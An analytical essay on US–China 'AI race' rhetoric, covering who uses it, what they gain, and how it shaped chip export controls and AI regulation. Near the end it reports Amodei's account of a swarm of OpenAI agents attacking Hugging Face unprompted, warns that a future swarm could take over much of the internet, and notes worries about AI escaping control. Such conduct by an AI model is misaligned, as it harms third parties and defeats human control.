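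People who read about climate change as a war saw it as more urgent and dangerous than people who read about it as a race, and were more willing to change their own behaviour. Those who read a version with neither metaphor tended to fall in between. So the word "race" did not create alarm here, and may have made climate change seem less pressing than using no metaphor.

This result counts against the idea that the word "race" creates urgency wherever it appears, but it may not carry over to AI. A race against climate change is a race against time, and everybody wins it together. The AI race has a foreign opponent, and many people call it an arms race, a term that borrows from war as well as sport. *War metaphors in public discourse* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2018), a later paper by the same team, also found that the effects of war metaphors depend heavily on context. "Race", "arms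 race" and "competition" might well have different effects when the subject is AI, and a study could check this by testing all three against a neutral description.

### Opinion on the AI race

A brief search found no survey experiment from 2024 to 2026 that varied race wording about AI and then measured support for regulation, speed or cooperation. The nearest equivalent appears in a 2019 report on American attitudes by GovAI, a research group then at Oxford. One part of it, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, describes an experiment on the dangers of an arms race.

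All participants read that leading analysts believed a US–China AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. One quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war. The third warned of the same risk but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this fed the arms race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant losing some American advantages.

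The article about staying ahead of China and the one quoting Hawking made little difference. The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. It is strange that only one of the two warnings of catastrophic war had an effect. The messenger may have mattered, the Hawking article's appeal to common humanity may have weakened its warning, or the Musk result may be partly luck.

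The experiment cannot show what effect the phrase "arms race" has, because the control group read it too. The phrase may have influenced participants before they reached the article about staying ahead. Many may also have already believed that China was strong in AI. In the same survey, 52% of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46% of those asked about the United States said the same of American research.

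Participants did not treat racing and cooperating as opposites, however. On average they weakly agreed with both proposals, and GovAI found almost no correlation between their answers to the two (−0.05). Even after reading that an arms race was beginning, these Americans could still consider cooperation, which critics worry that race rhetoric makes unthinkable.

*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports an online experiment that reminded Chinese internet users of either the competition with the United States over AI or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, then measured their willingness to share personal data with companies and the government. The finding in the title suggests that rivalry can make people less protective of their privacy. But sanctions also do harm, besides being a sign of competition, so the finding is weak evidence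 about the effect of the word "race" itself.

Other frames can shift opinion on AI rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko in which presenting AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. This suggests that framing can influence even people who know about a subject.

Years of race talk have not turned the public against regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed seven countries and found that people in the United Kingdom and the two supposed racers, China and the United States, agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation. Support might have been higher without the rhetoric, and a person can want regulation in general but oppose a particular rule that seems to help China. Even so, if American politicians have weakened rules to win a race, they probably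 did not do so because voters had stopped wanting regulation.

### From survey respondents to officials

None of these experiments tested officials, and there is reason to expect officials to respond differently, because many already have firm views. A senator who has spent years on China policy, for example, probably won't change her mind because of one word. In the first two experiments by Steen and colleagues, the odds of preferring enforcement after reading the report were roughly 7 and 14 times higher for people who had preferred it beforehand than for other people.

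Expertise could strengthen or weaken a metaphor's effect. Steen and colleagues note that some studies find framing strongest among people with little political knowledge, while others find that it works only on people who have some. They also suggest that metaphors may matter only when people need them to understand the subject. Nearly everyone has an idea of what crime is, but a legislator without a technical background may have no way to picture competition over AI except as a race. In that case "race" could influence her more than "beast" influenced the people in the crime experiments.

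The experiments also measure the effect of reading the metaphor once, usually just before answering a question. Officials hear about the AI race for years, from colleagues, lobbyists and the press. Repetition might strengthen a small effect, especially if the metaphor also guides what they choose to read. But officials, unlike the participants, also hear from people who reject the metaphor.

Finally, the word could change policy without changing anybody's opinion. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. This is an anecdote, but it describes something a survey would miss. An official who privately doubts that there is a race may still vote for a bill because beating China is easy to defend to voters, or may invoke the race to win over colleagues. To detect this, researchers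 would need voting records, drafts of bills, and information about who was using the word and what they stood to gain.

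## Who says there is a race, and what do they gain?

Many of the people who have warned American officials about an AI race with China were also asking those officials for something, such as a contract, lighter regulation or a limit on what a competitor could buy. Their warnings are therefore weak evidence of a race on their own, though the people who gave them may have been sincere and right.

### From China's plan to "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

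American fears of losing an AI race to China began in 2017, according to Transformer. China's State Council published its national AI plan that July, and in September Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS wrote in a sponsored article in The Atlantic that the United States faced a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

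Technology companies soon began using the idea of a race to argue against regulation. In 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of users. Zuckerberg, who had been courting the Chinese government two years earlier, warned them of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies, and said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind.

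In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory panel, wrote that China's plans, resources and progress "should concern all Americans". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from the tech industry. It recommended tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. It also recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers, which would mean more government business for the members' own industry.

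Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the prize in the supposed race had mostly been industrial or military leadership. After the release, senior officials in the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the resulting narrative as a zero-sum contest won by whoever first reaches something like AGI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a strategy for such a contest in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", calling it an "entente" and crediting it to a RAND draft. Allied countries would build AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. In Transformer's summary, authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits or face a superior, AI-equipped military.

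The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. DeepSeek had just released its reasoning model, R1, and within days the Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, repeated the claim that it was AI's "Sputnik moment". At a Senate hearing that May, Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites both as evidence that the framing is bipartisan. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, says the rhetoric has grown from an occasional talking point into an increasingly institutionalised position.

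In September 2026, during a public argument over whether AI companies should slow down, Trump claimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, draws on a Reuters report from that week. Asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Zuckerberg had given senators much the same answer eight years earlier.

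### How common is the language?

A list of quotations like this one can make race talk seem universal. "Mainframes", a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is an attempt to measure how common it is. The researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles, published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, for the "competition frame", meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more governments or companies. The number of articles using it grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan.

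Most of the articles CSET studied used the frame to explain the state of the world, while an increasing share used it to motivate a change or criticised the frame itself. The Americans most often associated with using it to motivate change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Outside the United States, the leading institutions were the French and Russian governments. The Chinese government was not among them, which fits the view that Beijing rarely presented itself as racing, although English-language outlets would miss much of what Chinese officials say at home.

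*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to 325 US news sources. It found 125,567 articles from 2012 to 2020 that mentioned AI, but only 1,702 uses of the competition frame. In 2020 the frame appeared in 1.3% of articles about AI. It was still the most common of the four frames studied, with about as many uses that year as the other three (killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush) combined. But more than 95% of the articles used none of the four, and many were plain financial reporting.

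Race language was rarer in the press than its critics might suppose, at least up to 2020. But the method is crude. The researchers looked for mentions of AI within 20 characters of terms such as "arms race", "battle", "competition" and "strategic advantage". This would miss an alarming article about Chinese progress that used other words, and it could count a software firm promising its customers a strategic advantage. About 30% of the uses came from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute press releases, so much of this race talk may be ordinary advertising.

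The counts also stop two years before ChatGPT's release. They measure frequency rather than influence, and one statement to a Senate committee may matter more than many press releases.

### What each company wanted

"When the chips are down", an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines the most influential speakers, technology companies and their allies, as "power brokers" in the supposed race. One of the four also wrote the Transformer article based on the paper. The article uses documentary evidence, comparing testimony, advertisements, essays and submissions to the government with what the speakers asked for, the contracts they won and the officials they knew.

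| Who invoked the race | What they sought | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI | Contracts: up to $10 billion for Palantir, and $249 million for Scale in 2022 |
| Meta | Freedom from limits that Chinese companies did not face | Fewer restrictions on its products |
| OpenAI | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules on training data | Lower costs and a large customer |
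| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chip exports | Sales in China |

OpenAI used the argument most widely. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, it mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. When the issue is whether AI companies should pay authors for using their books, for example, the argument that Chinese developers can use the same books for free shifts the debate from what companies owe authors to national strength. This makes the authors' claims easier to set aside.

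Some of these companies also had connections in government. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's senior technology advisers, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Jacob Helberg, who sat on the commission that recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, advised Palantir's chief executive. The Biden administration drew on a different network, which included Schmidt, RAND and CSET. Several of the officials behind its chip controls, who were acting on the idea of a race, had worked at CSET, the centre that measured race language.

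The article shows that many powerful people had something to gain from the rhetoric, but not how much it helped them. Palantir might have won its contracts anyway. To measure this, researchers would need to compare companies that talked about China with similar companies that did not, or compare one company's requests with and without the China argument.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer, which published the article. It also funded CSET and RAND and once gave OpenAI $30 million. The article discloses this and names Open Philanthropy among the groups that appear to have shaped Biden's policy, so the funding gives more reason to doubt what the article leaves out than what it says about that network.

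### Chips: one premise, opposite policies

People on both sides of the debate over chip exports accept the idea of an AI race, so the debate is a good test of how much that idea determines which policy people support.

The argument for restricting sales of advanced chips to China is that each sale gives away part of the American lead in computing power. US companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, according to Foreign Affairs. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that in 2026 the Chinese company Huawei will produce 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States. He calls computing power China's main chokepoint "in the AI race" and thinks the American advantage will last only if policy preserves it.

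Opponents of export controls argue that the controls give foreign customers a reason to buy or build alternatives, and that Chinese chipmakers then gain the sales and experience they need to compete abroad. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, preferred having Chinese AI systems run on American chips to giving China an incentive to make its own.

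Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that two speakers at an event in September 2025 disagreed about selling chips to China. The Trump administration was planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips there in return for 15% of the revenue. Amodei said this was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, the head of AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls, but saw an opportunity to spread American technology around the world.

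Policy commentary is split in the same way, as two pieces with very similar titles show. Brands (2025), in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, warned that Trump was gutting policies that might hold Beijing back. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* blames poorly communicated export controls for driving other countries away from American suppliers.

Part of the disagreement is about what winning means. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military from economic victory. Strict export controls make sense for a government preparing for a war fought with AI weapons, but they hinder one that wants other countries to buy American technology.

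The two sides also disagree about how soon the decisive moment will come. Suppose export controls halve Chinese developers' computing power for five years, but also lead Chinese chipmakers to catch up in five years instead of fifteen. The controls are well worth it for the United States if AGI arrives in three years and gives its builder a decisive strategic advantage, but they backfire if it arrives in ten. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Saying that there is a race does not help anyone decide between these cases.

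New evidence has not settled the matter, because each side can fit it into its own story. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how the US government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek had trained the model on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US controls on exports to China. American officials took the model's success as a sign that the controls leaked and needed tightening. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, took it as proof that the controls had failed. Engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software, while Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price.

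If R1 had been a poor model, supporters of controls could have said that the controls were working. Better evidence would be how many restricted chips reach China illegally, or what Chinese developers would build if they had more chips. Feith notes that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. That is a good reason to think the controls slow China down, whether or not there is a race.

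Liu and Widder conclude that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". This goes too far, because Beijing's reported push to match Mythos in 2026 suggests that at least part of the commentary now describes something real. The chip debate supports the narrower conclusion that the premise of a race gives people a reason to act but doesn't establish what they should do. Anyone who uses it to argue for a particular chip policy still has to explain what winning would be and how the policy would achieve it.

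The premise has some basis, though. Nearly everyone in this debate assumes American policy should aim to keep the United States ahead of China, so a proposal that would benefit both countries equally has no obvious place in it. An agreement by both governments to limit the largest training runs might make everyone safer and still look pointless, because it would not improve either country's position relative to the other.

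### The racial argument

The rhetoric is vague about policy but usually names the opponent. Kerry McInerney, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in "Yellow Techno-Peril" (2024) that American talk of an AI arms race with China draws on the old racist idea of a "Yellow Peril", in which Asian peoples threaten to overrun the West. She argued that such talk presents the contest as a clash of civilisations. If she is right, the rhetoric could cause harm that has little to do with unsafe AI, such as suspicion of Chinese-born researchers in American laboratories.

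Some people describe AI competition with China as a war or a conflict of values. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, telling Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". She argues that, for many people, the race has become a battle for the future of human progress that the Chinese must lose. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* quotes a warning that China will program AI "with Chinese values". Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026) describes AI hype as merged with "China threat" hysteria.

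Racism explains other examples less well. OpenAI's submission contrasted "democratic principles" with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", which names a political party and a form of government, and a Chinese dissident might say the same. The phrase "Chinese values" is different because it attributes the danger to a culture that includes the dissident. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has named both China and Russia as adversaries who must not "own AI", and comparisons with Sputnik come from a rivalry with a mostly white superpower. Hostility to a rival state can therefore explain much of this language without racism, even if racism makes some of it more persuasive.

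Researchers could separate the two by showing people the same article about an AI race, with either China or Russia as the rival, and then asking about policy and about immigrants from that country. Without such a test, the evidence supports McInerney's argument better as an account of where some of the imagery comes from than as an explanation of why the rhetoric works. The argument also doesn't settle whether China is racing, since people can describe a real rival in racist terms.

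### Belief or interest?

According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning "was just being used as a sales pitch".

This is one official's opinion of another man's motives. Somebody who believed in a Chinese crash programme would also have asked for money. But the claim was specific, and nothing in the public record supports it.

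The best evidence of sincerity comes from the Biden administration. Amadori and colleagues quote two Axios journalists who spoke with senior officials on condition of anonymity. The administration publicly talked about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs as well as China, but in these conversations officials were "unusually blunt" that every move was meant to keep China from getting there first. People who merely find an argument useful should lean on it more in public than in private, and these officials did the opposite. Internal memos would be better evidence, since officials talking to reporters may have been trying to influence coverage.

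It also helps to look for statements that go against the speaker's interests. Su's support for controlling the most advanced chips is a modest example, since her company sells chips. Amodei's opposition to the sales is harder to interpret. Anthropic does not sell chips, and the policy he favours would hold back its Chinese competitors, so he would have reason to take this position whether or not he feared a Chinese victory.

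A company's actions may reveal more about its motives than its public statements do. A company that fears a Chinese victory should spend heavily on keeping Chinese spies from stealing its models, because a stolen model gives away the lead. It should also welcome inspections that would show whether its security is good enough. If it warns about China only when it wants a subsidy or an exemption, and neglects security the rest of the time, self-interest explains the warnings better than fear does.

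Changes of position are harder to interpret. Zuckerberg began warning about Chinese competitors after trying to court Beijing, while Congress was considering new rules for his company. He may have learned something about China or had less to lose by criticising it. It would help to know what he told colleagues in 2016, when a warning would have been inconvenient.

People who think that AI will decide the balance of power often have an interest in promoting that belief, because they tend to work on AI, invest in it or fund others who agree. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had urged the United States to build enough computing power to beat China, started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The investments suggest that he expected the construction boom he had called for, but they also gave him a financial reason to keep calling for it. The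 fund could profit from the boom even if China never raced.

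## Has race rhetoric weakened rules on AI?

Several of the companies that warned Washington about a race with China also wanted fewer rules at home, and they got some of what they wanted. Since 2024, American politicians have vetoed, revoked or blocked several AI rules, often after warnings that China would benefit. But most of these politicians also had other reasons, and the warnings sometimes failed.

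### The argument for giving up rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, calls the reasoning behind such decisions the "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view, any rule a country imposes on its own developers helps a rival, because it slows only those developers. If the contest matters enough, every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than preventing the harm the rule addresses. A government should therefore do without safeguards until it has won, and then regulate from a position of strength.

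When one country drops a safeguard, officials in a rival country can cite that as a reason to drop their own. If they do, both countries end up less safe and neither gains a lasting lead.

Abiri has plenty of evidence that American politicians and companies argue like this, but much less that one country loosening its rules causes another to do the same. His main Chinese example is a set of rules on generative AI from July 2023. The final rules were much lighter than the draft because regulators abandoned a plan to license every service in advance, though they kept compulsory security assessments. But the United States had no comparable safeguards to give up then, and President Biden was about to add some, so the Chinese regulators can't have been responding to a loosening of American rules. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial.

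International agreements fit his account somewhat better. The only binding commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a 2023 summit on AI safety, was to meet again. But diplomats often produce vague declarations even when nobody is racing.

### What a rule costs

The Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a lead gained by deregulating lasts, rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first makes a country safer even with weaker safeguards.

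On the first, Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which tracks Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, despite the large American advantage in computing power. The overall gap was 2.7% in the 2026 index, according to Qi's Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026). These figures suggest that a small American lead persists, but users' preferences are a poor guide to which country could build the better cyberweapon.

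Both sides can also cite a small lead. Abiri thinks it is too brief to justify lasting risks, while someone who expects a few months to decide everything won't want to lose any of that time to compliance. Abiri concedes that accepting the risks might be rational if a year's superiority brought decisive strategic benefits, so this part of the dispute depends on whether a lead would bring such benefits.

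Abiri's evidence that rules place little burden on companies comes mostly from other industries. The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. This shows that a regulator can become faster, but not that companies would be slower without one. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test products under supervision, and those that finished the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But they may have been better firms to begin with. One survey that Abiri presents as early evidence about AI regulation asked investors about digital assets. He also gives a counterexample, the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

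The most relevant case is in China, where Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators finished a security assessment. So David Sacks was wrong to suggest in January 2025 that China would "obviously not" burden its own companies. But six months is a large part of any lead the United States has. According to Abiri, most leading Chinese models later got through the process within weeks, so how much a licensing rule delays companies depends heavily on how well officials run it.

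Most American proposals require much less than a licence. Utah's HB 286, for example, would have made the largest developers publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This seems unlikely to delay a model by more than a few days. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. Even if the estimate is right, it concerns how quickly businesses adopt AI, not which country has the best models.

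Rules that slow AI development, by contrast, could shrink an American lead. In November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Suppose that American companies are six months ahead and produce a new generation of models every six months. A two-month wait would lengthen each generation to eight months. If Chinese companies kept up their own pace, they would catch up after three generations.

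Slowing American AI might slow Chinese AI too. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment compares the US to a speedboat and China to the water-skier it pulls, because Chinese companies rely on distilling American models. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) uses his comparison to argue that a slowdown would slow both countries. This is plausible for a short delay, but during a long one, Chinese companies could rely more on their own research and eventually overtake American ones.

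Whether a country is safer for developing AI first with weak safeguards depends on who uses the technology. Business Standard describes a September 2026 Anthropic report on foreign actors, some in China, Russia and Iran, who used its Claude models for cyber operations and surveillance. A country's rivals can therefore benefit directly when its companies release models without good safeguards.

The race argument is fairly strong against rules that limit the speed of AI development, but weak against rules that require companies to disclose what they are doing. American politicians have mostly used it against state laws that do not limit the speed of development.

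### A veto, a repeal and a plan

California's SB 1047 was stricter than the Utah bill. It would have required developers to adopt safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to keep the ability to shut those models down. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter, in which it argued that AI mattered too much to American competitiveness and national security for states to regulate the most advanced models.

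Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but his veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of their use, and might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He also had a local reason for caution, noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

A year later, when talk of a race with China was much louder, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. If fear of China had driven his first decision, it should have influenced the second at least as much. The differences between the bills explain both decisions better.

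Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. A week later, Sacks wrote that the success of DeepSeek's R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke it. But R1 cannot have been the reason, because Republicans had already promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas".

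The administration then asked for advice on an AI Action Plan. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models, and said policy would determine who won a "global AI competition". OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and proposed a voluntary partnership with the government. The plan, published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*, told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds, which gave states a financial reason to regulate less.

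But the plan also supported research into how AI systems work and government testing of advanced models for national security risks, which suggests the government did not want to drop every safeguard. Trump had been calling existing safeguards "onerous" since January, so he would probably have produced a deregulatory plan anyway. Citing a race gave him a justification that many Democrats also accepted, and it may have made the threat to states' funding easier to defend.

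### The moratorium

The most ambitious attempt to use the race argument against AI rules failed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. Senator Ted Cruz, who championed the moratorium, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

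The House vote is weak evidence of how persuasive this argument was, because the moratorium was a small part of a huge tax and spending bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had.

On 1 July, senators voted separately on the moratorium and removed it by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise had collapsed. Even so, the argument had failed with senators who fully accepted its premise. Maria Cantwell, who had also called for beating China, helped lead the effort to remove the moratorium. Her Republican ally Marsha Blackburn worried that it would stop states from protecting children and musicians. Both could accept that there was a race and still vote for removal if they doubted that winning it required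 giving up these protections.

Over eighteen months, the leading House proposal went from a ten-year freeze on state AI laws to a federal minimum that states could exceed. A House discussion draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan outlined a version that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

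### Pressure on the states

After the moratorium failed, Trump tried to get a similar result without Congress. In his executive order of 11 December 2025, he described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and argued that American companies must be free from cumbersome regulation to win it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

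Race rhetoric was not the only argument behind the order. States had introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by the CCIA's count, and a company that operates nationwide has good reason to prefer one set of rules to fifty. Matt Schruers, the association's president, said at a debate in December 2026 that conflicting requirements fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument does not depend on competition with China, but it supports only a single standard, which could be strict. It becomes an argument for a weak standard when combined with the claim that regulation would make the US lose the race.

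The best evidence that the policy stopped a rule comes from Utah. HB 286 had cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill". The bill failed in the senate. Its author, Republican Doug Fiefia, says he withdrew it and will bring it back.

White House opposition was probably decisive, but the role of race rhetoric is less certain. Trump justified his opposition to state rules by the need to win, but Utah's Republicans may just have been unwilling to defy a Republican president. If so, the rhetoric mattered only as far as it influenced Trump's own position. Republican voters in Fiefia's district did not seem to mind his bill, since he beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

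xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure partly explains the change, but Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it. Colorado might well have weakened the law without any talk of China.

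Other states still passed AI laws. Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to follow safety protocols and report incidents, days after Trump's December order. She had negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. These made it weaker than the version the legislature had passed, but gave two of the country's largest states similar rules. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the CCIA had asked him to veto, citing a "fragmented regulatory environment" rather than China.

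These cases leave out bills that legislators never introduced because they expected Washington to object. Race rhetoric may have had some of its largest effects on those bills, but finding those effects would require interviews or drafts.

### The September 2026 dispute

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies asked to slow down, so their interest in avoiding rules no longer aligned with the race argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

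Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He stressed that slowing down did not mean halting, and wrote that more time would also allow "necessary public deliberations", which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared race rhetoric would crowd out.

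But the plan also included a version of the race argument. Amodei wrote that he agreed with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argued that democracies could therefore slow down only as much as their lead allowed, and he wanted that lead to be "as large as possible". To protect it, he asked for a ban on selling advanced chips to China and a crackdown on smuggling and unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

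In 2023 Amodei told Congress that pausing American AI development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". By 2026 he had changed his view of the technology, though his view of China had changed little. This is good evidence that someone can believe the US is in a rivalry with China and still want to slow AI development.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but objects that Amodei never says what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. Bauschard also finds a contradiction between Amodei's writing on safety, where AI systems might escape human control, and his writing on China, where they remain obedient tools of the state that builds them. Amodei partly answers this by saying that Chinese projects would run the same risk of losing control of their systems, and that military domination would follow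 if they kept control. He still needs to explain how a lead in AI models would become military domination, since drones also require factories, minerals and trained crews.

Other executives quickly supported him. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the proposal. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman committed OpenAI to outside evaluators too. But a few days later, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reported that none of them had named a model that would be delayed as a result.

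Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days, while speaking to reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said that "the only one that is happy about it is China". In the same post, he claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*).

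The next day the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that the United States would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium. Race language makes this mistake easy, because slowing down in a race seems little different from dropping out. Bessent took a more moderate view, saying that AI companies should be accountable for what they create but that it was important to stay ahead of China. That is close to Amodei's position, and leaves open how much caution the US lead would allow.

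The proposal was also poorly received abroad. Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Ma Jihua, a Chinese industry analyst, told the Global Times that no company would really slow down, and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Amodei made these Chinese suspicions more plausible by calling for tighter chip restrictions on China in the same essay in which he asked for Beijing's eventual cooperation.

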